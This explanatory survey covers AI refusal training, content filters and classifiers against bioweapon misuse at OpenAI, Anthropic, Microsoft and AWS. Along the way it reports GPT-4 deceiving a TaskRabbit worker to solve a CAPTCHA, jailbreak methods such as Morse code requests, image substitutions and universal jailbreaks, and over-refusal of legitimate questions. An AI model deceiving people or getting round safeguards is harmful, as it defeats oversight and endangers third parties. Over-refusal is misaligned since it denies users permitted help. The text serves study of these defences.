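OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the effect on a borderline question about where to find cheap cigarettes. An early GPT-4 refused to answer, although adults can legally buy cigarettes. If the prompt was marked as safe, the classifier would label that reply a refusal and it would earn no extra reward, while a useful answer would. The later version warned about smoking, then suggested discount shops and duty-free stores. To teach the model finer distinctions, OpenAI also had its models rewrite disallowed requests into very similar harmless ones, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 answered those.

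### Constitutional AI

Anthropic instead replaced human judgments of harm with about ten written principles, which it called a constitution. Bai and colleagues start with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends a made-up app. The researchers then tell it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. Next, they tell it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. In the new reply, the model advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.

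The researchers can repeat this cycle several times, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then pair the original request with the final reply and fine-tune a pretrained model on many such pairs. The new model should give the revised kind of answer without the criticism first.

The second stage works like RLHF with an AI system as the judge. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful request, and a model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. If one reply to the wifi request says only "I can't help", while the other explains the refusal and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, a model applying a principle that favours explanation would choose the second. Anthropic combined these choices with human judgments of helpfulness to train the model that supplies the reward.

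In Anthropic's tests, crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. Their instructions were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This probably favoured the new method, since the older models had learned from people who rewarded evasion.

Constitutional AI also makes the rules easier to change, because a developer can edit a sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of new human labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that automating the judgments could make them harder to inspect.

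### Seven months between training and release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It reports spending six months in between on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk, tried to make the model misbehave. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool, and used it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. The drug was harmless, but the same steps could work for a dangerous substance.

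The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not. In one task, however, the model got a worker from the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight. The center had only earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require access to the final version and the ability to fine-tune it.

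OpenAI found that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. When completing sentence openings from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations, not from the outside experts who looked for problems.

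GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so it could receive about 5.6 times as many before it answered more of them in total. But each answer could do more damage. OpenAI found that without safeguards GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models did. The 82% figure reflects the lower chance of harm per use but not the probable rise in its severity.

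OpenAI reports that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after human feedback training. However, the training made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to whether its answer was correct.

GPT-4 probably did not need this work to reach the market. Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI's launch, and kept it open despite its bad behaviour. Without refusal training, OpenAI would most likely still have released GPT-4, perhaps a few months earlier and with more embarrassing answers.

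OpenAI also considered waiting longer. It asked expert forecasters how the launch might intensify competition between AI developers and weaken safety standards. They predicted that either a further six-month delay or quieter publicity would reduce this effect. OpenAI still launched in March. The safety work reduced the harm from each request but did little to limit the competition that the release would encourage.

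### Image input and the problem of faces

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 could read images as well as text, but for the next six months most users could only give it text. IAPP's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT image analysis feature* (2023) cites a New York Times report that the company wanted to deal with privacy concerns about faces before a public release.

The model could mainly identify public figures, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. It recognised Sam Altman but not other OpenAI employees. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric data such as faceprints, so a public release could have brought legal trouble. OpenAI also worried that the model would make inappropriate comments about people's gender or emotional state.

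OpenAI trained the model to refuse three kinds of question about people in pictures: who they were, what sensitive traits they had (such as age or race), and anything the picture couldn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives the example of a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?", for which the desired answer was a one-sentence apology. OpenAI collected such examples from testers trying to provoke bad answers, and had people review them before training.

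Image input also gave users a new way to ask for help with crimes. A user could replace the word "kill" with a photograph of a knife, so that neither the text nor the picture looked harmful alone. OpenAI made training examples of this kind by having GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases in written requests, then replacing those phrases with images from the web. Users could also hide a forbidden request in a screenshot, so OpenAI added software outside the model to read and check any text in uploaded pictures.

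OpenAI reported these results from its own tests:

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Identify a person in a photograph | More than 98% |
| Give advice on illegal acts | 97.2% |
| Draw an unsupported conclusion about a person | 100% |
| Answer a disallowed text request sent as a screenshot | 100%, with the help of checks outside the model |

The share of people the model identified correctly fell to 0%. Outside testers found that the model usually refused to write about a well-known hate group when a user named it, but might not refuse when the user gave a lesser-known name or symbol.

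### What blind users contributed

Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing GPT-4's image input in March 2023. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part at first. By September, 16,000 were taking part and requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester, Jonathan Mosen, used it to tell shampoo from conditioner and shower gel in a hotel bathroom.

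The testers found that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence, such as describing a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes reported that errors became rarer and less serious during the pilot, but it still warned users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

The pilot also showed why OpenAI couldn't reject every picture with a person in it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), users valued conversations about images in which people happened to appear, such as when someone was on television while the user was trying to work out the remote control settings. OpenAI could preserve this use by making refusals depend on the question.

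Many testers asked for descriptions of the people they met, of relatives in photographs and of their own faces. During the test, OpenAI's system began to obscure faces or leave out descriptions of them. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes called this frustrating and stressed that describing a face is different from identifying the person. OpenAI said it was designing a way for the app to describe people without naming them.

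On 25 September 2023, OpenAI began giving image input to paying ChatGPT users. The case that refusal training made commercial release possible is stronger for image input than for GPT-4's text version, because OpenAI had delayed image input over a specific privacy problem and then trained the model to avoid it. OpenAI also worked on reducing ordinary errors during those months, so privacy may not explain the whole delay.

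But by July, Microsoft was already offering image input to some Bing users with a "privacy blur" that hid faces. Without refusal training, OpenAI could probably have released a version with blurred faces at about the same time. That version would have been less useful, and blurring does not block harmful requests in screenshots, but it would have dealt with much of the legal risk.

### Measuring over-refusal

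A test of only harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. OpenAI's figures for photographs have this weakness because they don't show how many harmless questions about people the model declined. OpenAI conceded that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect".

A better test includes harmless requests and scores the usefulness of the answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe such a test at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sorted them into benign, malicious and dual-use requests. A dual-use request seems legitimate, but a detailed answer could do harm. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4, so an unnecessary refusal lowered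 the helpfulness score even though it counted as safe.

The researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so a model gets no credit for a useful but dangerous answer. This also means that two models' averages can cover different prompts. If one model answers the hardest questions unsafely, its average excludes those questions.

### From refusals to safe completions

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the trouble with refusals using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had refusal training, gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but the model had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, which is easy to disguise.

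For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used a method it calls safe completions. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

r = h × s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. To illustrate with invented scores, complete instructions for something dangerous might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal with good safety advice 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training on this product therefore rewards the model for being as useful as it can within the rules.

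GPT-5 declined to give the figures when asked the more innocent version of the pyrotechnics question. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

OpenAI also changed its content rules. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse requests that came too close to asking for instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of common methods, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

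To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. The second was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on other prompts. Its failures were also less severe, and its answers were substantially more helpful. OpenAI ran and graded these tests itself, with some human review.

However, the reward lets greater helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. Borderline answers get intermediate safety scores, so an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.8 earns 0.8, more than a fully safe answer with h = 0.6. Safe completions also give users some information that the older models would have withheld. OpenAI judges this information harmless, but someone could try to assemble a dangerous answer from several general ones.

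Refusals are still used. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal-centred safety as potentially shallow and brittle, but its method keeps the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

### Why refusals were not enough for the most dangerous requests

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and that training had to be combined with monitoring. It had trained the model on attacks by its contractors, which helped but did not solve the problem. Shane Jones, a software engineer, later found that GPT-4 would sometimes forward image requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

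Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses 97.2% of requests for illegal advice, as GPT-4 did in the image tests, and an attacker tries 25 different versions. If each has an independent 2.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.972²⁵ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker would learn from failed ones. An occasional failure by the model adds little to the total harm from offensive jokes or bad medical advice, but one complete answer could be enough for someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

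With safe completions, the model's response depends less on how a request is worded, but the safeguard is still part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added separate classifiers for biological weapons requests, which can block an answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model.

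## Content filters as a condition of business sales

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI added classifiers for biological weapons, cloud companies had spent at least two years selling language models with separate classifiers. The earlier classifiers dealt with more ordinary problems. A bank or retailer that puts a chatbot on its website worries about insults, sexual content and lawsuits. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service lets companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. It includes a filter that customers can only partly weaken, and its contract rewards them for keeping other filters on.

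### How Azure's filter works

The filter is a set of classifiers that run alongside the language model. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category the classifiers rate the customer's request as safe, low, medium or high, and then rate the model's answer the same way. By default, Azure blocks anything rated medium or high.

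Microsoft defines these ratings in detail. For example, it rates a historical reference to genocide as medium for violence even if the text doesn't endorse it, so a publisher of history textbooks could have trouble with the default setting. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

Customers can change each category's threshold separately for requests and answers. Any customer can tighten the filter to block low-severity content as well, or loosen it to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a category off or to have the filter label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one, so new customers must accept the blocking of high-severity content as a condition of sale.

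Microsoft's newer documentation describes the "high" threshold as the most restrictive, although it blocks the least content. A customer who relied on that description could weaken a filter while trying to strengthen it.

Suppose a hospital uses the service to summarise patients' notes. One note records that a patient has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's death and wants help. Under Microsoft's definitions this is low severity, so the request reaches the model. Another describes a patient's fantasies about suicide, which count as medium severity, so Azure blocks the request and the hospital's software receives an error code instead of a summary.

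The hospital then loosens the self-harm threshold for requests, and the second note reaches the model, which writes a summary that repeats the fantasies. But the hospital left the threshold for answers at medium, so Azure withholds the summary and marks the response as filtered. If the hospital had displayed answers while the model was still writing them, staff might have read the beginning before the filter stopped the rest.

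When the filter fails, Microsoft prioritizes keeping the service running over filtering. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it and adds an error notice that the customer's software has to look for.

Real customers have had problems like the hospital's. An answer on Microsoft's support forum acknowledges that the default filters sometimes block legitimate text. Another, about clinical transcripts, advises organisations to apply for modified filters and submit examples of the blocked phrases, a risk assessment and evidence of their privacy controls.

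Microsoft has extended the filter to agents, systems that use a model to operate other software. The filter can check the commands an agent sends and the data that comes back, though this feature is still in preview. Microsoft warns that an agent's own settings completely replace those of the underlying model, so Azure doesn't scan commands or returned data if those settings leave them out.

### Filters as the price of legal cover

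A language model can reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, articles or computer code. Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, wrote for Microsoft that many customers were worried about infringement claims. Microsoft had a product to sell, but it also committed money to the problem. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, extended to Azure OpenAI in 2023, it defends customers against copyright claims over the service's output and pays any judgment.

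Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions for the cover. A customer must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test its own product for copied material and keep the results. A product that writes text must also block known protected text and attempted jailbreaks. One that writes code must block jailbreaks too, but it may label code that matches public sources instead of blocking it, if the customer obeys the licence. If someone sues, the customer must prove it met all the conditions.

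Customers can turn off the copyright and jailbreak filters without approval, but they then lose the seller's cover for copyright claims. Suppose a company faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost $5 million. The cover is worth $5,000 a year on average, and more to a small company that such a claim would bankrupt. If the filters wrongly block 200 answers a year worth $10 each, they cost the company $2,000, so it keeps them on, even if it would not have bought a copyright filter separately. Some of the demand for filters therefore comes from the seller's contract.

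Microsoft's copyright cover does not depend on the filters for the four harm categories, so a customer that loosens its hate filter keeps the cover. The customer must still follow Microsoft's code of conduct but has no similar financial reason to keep the hate filter strict.

Directions on Microsoft (2023), an independent analyst firm, warned that the conditions might act like a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. Its analyst Cherry pointed out that customers must have the right to use whatever they put into the system, and often can't tell whether they do. The list of required filters is precise, but it doesn't help customers determine whether they have that right.

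Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a similar promise in vaguer terms. It offers cover with no cap on damages, but withdraws it from customers who interfere with or fail to enable "available filters and other tools". Because AWS doesn't specify which filters, a cautious customer would turn on all of them. The promise covers only Amazon's own models and services. A company that uses another developer's model through Bedrock, the AWS service for renting language models, must rely on that developer's terms.

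### Amazon's filter and an open alternative

AWS sells a configurable filter called Bedrock Guardrails, which it announced at its annual conference. Reuters' *Amazon looks to lure corporate customers with generative AI safety measures* described the pitch to big companies as protection from legal and reputational damage. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the examples of a bank that blocks questions about illegal investment advice and a call centre that removes personal details from transcripts.

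Amazon's filter has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. It rates how confident the classifier is that a text belongs to a category, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, while Azure's filter rates how severe the text is. A mild but obvious insult can therefore score high on Amazon's scale, while a serious but veiled threat can score low. To catch the threat, a customer needs a strict setting, which will also block more harmless text. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* says customers can set each category anywhere from none to high, separately for requests and answers.

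Llama Guard, which Meta first released in December 2023, is a classifier with public weights that companies can run on their own machines. It takes a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, then labels the latest message safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the category it falls under. A company can rewrite the list or remove the filter without anyone's permission.

Independent tests have found large weaknesses in such filters. *WildGuard* (2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, tested the first Llama Guard on harmful requests. The filter's score, which combined misses and false positives, was roughly half as high on jailbreaks as on plain questions. In 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The weakest missed about half of the jailbreaks. One of the stricter filters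 blocked more than a tenth of the harmless prompts, while the other two blocked almost none. Palo Alto Networks sells competing products, so it had an interest in finding faults.

Even an accurate filter will produce mostly false positives if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's million requests are harmful, and that its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

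harmful requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

harmless requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

About 92% of the blocked requests are harmless, and blocking each one may annoy a paying customer, while the company may never hear about the 100 harmful requests that got through. Businesses therefore have a reason to want adjustable filters and to make them less strict.

### Do buyers require filters?

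Official rules require content filters less often than sales material might suggest. The US standards agency NIST recommends them in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, but as one of many suggested actions in a voluntary framework. A July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it doesn't require filters for hate or violence. Its stated purpose was to stop developers from building political views into their models.

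The EU's AI Act regulates business users more directly. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, for instance, will have to follow the supplier's instructions, including any that require it to keep a filter on. Most customer service chatbots are not high-risk, so this requirement will not cover them. European law most clearly makes a filter a condition of sale in its ban on systems that can easily produce sexual images of people without their consent.

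Surveys suggest that buyers worry more about accuracy than about offensive content. McKinsey, a consulting firm, asked 1,363 people in early 2024 which risks of generative AI their organisations considered relevant, and inaccuracy was the most common answer. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses, found that those with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their business. Neither McKinsey nor the Bureau asked whether respondents would buy a model without a filter, so this evidence is only indirect.

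The best-known legal case about a company's chatbot also concerned accuracy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

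A filter for hate, sex, violence and self-harm would have passed the chatbot's answer, which was polite but wrong. Azure offers a check that compares an answer with the company's own documents and could have caught the mistake, but it is a preview feature and is off by default. The exchange took place before ChatGPT's launch, so although the case shows what companies are liable for, it isn't evidence of how modern chatbots fail.

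Businesses have also bought models with few restrictions, including the raw GPT-3. AWS opened Bedrock to all customers in September 2023, two months before it announced Guardrails, although some of the models on it had refusal training. Microsoft now offers other developers' models through Azure and notes that its content filter isn't available for some of them. The Defense Department announced its contract with xAI six days after Grok praised Hitler. Companies can download models with public weights and run them with no filter.

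Refusals and filters plausibly made it easier for cautious companies to put models in front of the public, but they did not make business adoption possible in general. A company that uses a model to sort its own invoices has little need for a hate filter, while a bank with a public chatbot could be badly hurt by a screenshot of one offensive reply. Without built-in filters, companies like the bank would probably have waited longer, used models only internally or bought a filter from someone else. Most of the growth in business use would have happened anyway, so little of it counts as offsetting. The balance is less certain for public chatbots, because nobody knows how many of them companies would have launched without the filters.

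### Whose interests the filters protect

A company has more reason to pay for a filter that protects its own reputation than for one that protects strangers, especially if nobody can trace the harm to the company. Azure's default settings and copyright conditions roughly follow this pattern. In the table below, the last two columns come from Microsoft's documentation, and the second column is a judgment about who benefits most.

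| What the filter detects | Who benefits most | Default setting | Condition of copyright cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | The buyer and its users | On | No |
| Attempted jailbreaks | The buyer and Microsoft | On | Yes, for text and code |
| Known protected text | Copyright owners and the buyer | On | Yes, for text |
| Code from public sources | Copyright owners and the buyer | On | Yes, for code |
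| Malicious instructions hidden in documents | The buyer and people whose data it holds | Off | No |
| Claims the source documents don't support | The buyer and its users | Off | No |
| Personal information | The people it identifies | Off | No |

Copyright owners are outsiders too, but they can sue, which gives the buyer a reason to care about harm to them. People whose personal details appear in an answer are less likely than copyright owners to find out. Microsoft may have left the personal information filter off by default because it is still in preview, so the setting is weak evidence of the company's priorities.

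Filtering for the four harm categories sometimes protects outsiders, for example by blocking threats that a user wants to send to someone. But the classifiers evaluate how a text reads, so they can miss harmful text that seems innocuous, such as a convincing scam email with no hate, sex or violence. Microsoft separately monitors use for signs of abuse, which probably protects a scammer's victims more than the content filter does.

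### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Defense Department already had a contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, when the two came into dispute over safeguards that protect third parties. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose.

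Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused two days later, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

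Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as writing that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, but that its measures were "illegal and baseless". She found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which doesn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage and suggests that the government wanted the product without the limits.

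On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a bad motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

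The majority's evidence included Claude's refusals as well as the contract. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates.

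A content filter is easier to remove than trained refusals, which matters to a buyer that wants fewer restrictions. Microsoft can switch off Azure's filter for an approved customer without changing the model, but customers usually depend on the developer to remove refusals trained into a model.

The two contractual limits protected people whom the Defense Department might watch or attack, but they only restricted the department itself. Business customers have also resisted safeguards that had drawbacks for them, as they did when Anthropic required 30 days of data retention. But the department is an unusual buyer, and it objected partly to letting a supplier decide how it operates. A limit on autonomous weapons is not unusual. AWS's standard policy also forbids customers to use its AI services for a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

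The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. Until Anthropic wins, defence contractors have a commercial reason to choose a supplier that accepts the department's terms.

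## Classifiers against biological weapons misuse: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against the use of their models for biological weapons. The companies did so because their own safety policies required such safeguards before certain models could be released. These safeguards mainly protect people other than the user, unlike content filters.

### A policy that ties release to safeguards

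Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. In the version in force in May 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included refusal training.

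When it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its policy also required the stronger protection for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. It had established this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

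As part of ASL-3, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

The rest concerns misuse by customers, and its aim is narrow. Experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time, often fails and requires repeated help. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which could give an attacker reliable help throughout the process, rather than on blocking single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. At launch its new classifiers covered only biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was trying to block only the worst of these, such as those that could cause a pandemic.

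Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower checks on stored conversations, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a plan to fix serious weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers. Like Constitutional AI, they start from written rules, but Anthropic uses the rules to train separate systems that guard the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as a list of allowed and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

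A language model with no refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add many ordinary requests so that the classifiers learn not to flag them. They then fine-tune two language models as classifiers on all this text. If a new danger appears, they can change the list of categories and generate new examples.

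One of the two classifiers reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer, and it can't wait for the end, because a chatbot shows its text as it writes. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The running estimate after token t is:

p(t) = the highest value of σ(z(i)) for any token i up to t

Here z(i) is the classifier's raw score after token i, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, as in RLHF. Suppose the system stops an answer when the probability passes 0.5, and the probabilities after four tokens would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The system stops after the third token. The low fourth value would not have helped, because the user would already have read the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the highest value alone could be unstable, so they started by training on each token's value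 and gradually switched to the highest.

### Tests of the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the best-known results do not all belong to the same one.

The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours over two months, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model's answer, no participant succeeded on more than six questions across all their attempts.

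Anthropic could not have sold this prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built cheaper classifiers for chemical weapons, with a much longer list of harmless content, and tested them with computer-generated attacks:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals on ordinary traffic | | 0.38 percentage points |
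| Added computing | | 23.7% |

The added refusals amount to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's research post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says this increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so it probably affected students and scientists most.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system guarded against chemical weapons requests. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Four of them got through all eight, but only in the last two days. One had found a universal jailbreak, and another came close to finding one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

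Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a product it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The result still showed that the classifiers could be broken. TIME reported that by the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic's reward programme had turned up one universal jailbreak, which the company fixed.

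An imperfect classifier may still stop a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate of their most successful participant. If a project has ten steps and needs a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting them all is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

That is about 1 in 170, but the calculation treats the steps as independent, and the researchers call their model illustrative. A jailbreak that works at one step may work at the next, and an attacker can try again after a refusal. Universal jailbreaks remove most of the protection of having many steps, which is why Anthropic worries about them so much.

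### The cheaper successor

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues described the added computing as practical. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, another Anthropic group that included some of the same people, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. This was harder to bypass but took 50% more computing.

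To reduce the computation required, they added a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
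|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is large and convincing. The older pair added about 24% to the cost of running a model in the 2025 tests, and relative to that figure the new system adds less than 1%. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which figure for the older pair is used. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the older pair themselves at 0.073%.

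It is less certain that the new system is harder to break. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in some 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert attackers outside it found some for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

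The lower cost matters for safety as well as profit. A developer under pressure has less reason to switch off a classifier that costs almost nothing to run, and can afford to use it on more models. Anthropic could also apply classifiers more broadly, as it did by blocking a wider range of biology requests on Fable 5.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI rated "High" in this area, according to Fortune (2025).

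OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. But OpenAI's earlier models had already been close, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single improvement looked important. In August it treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

Seven experts in biological safety and security each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its knowledge highly and thought it could save trained people days of research. But they expected that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgment, and some of the agent's mistakes could have set a project back by months.

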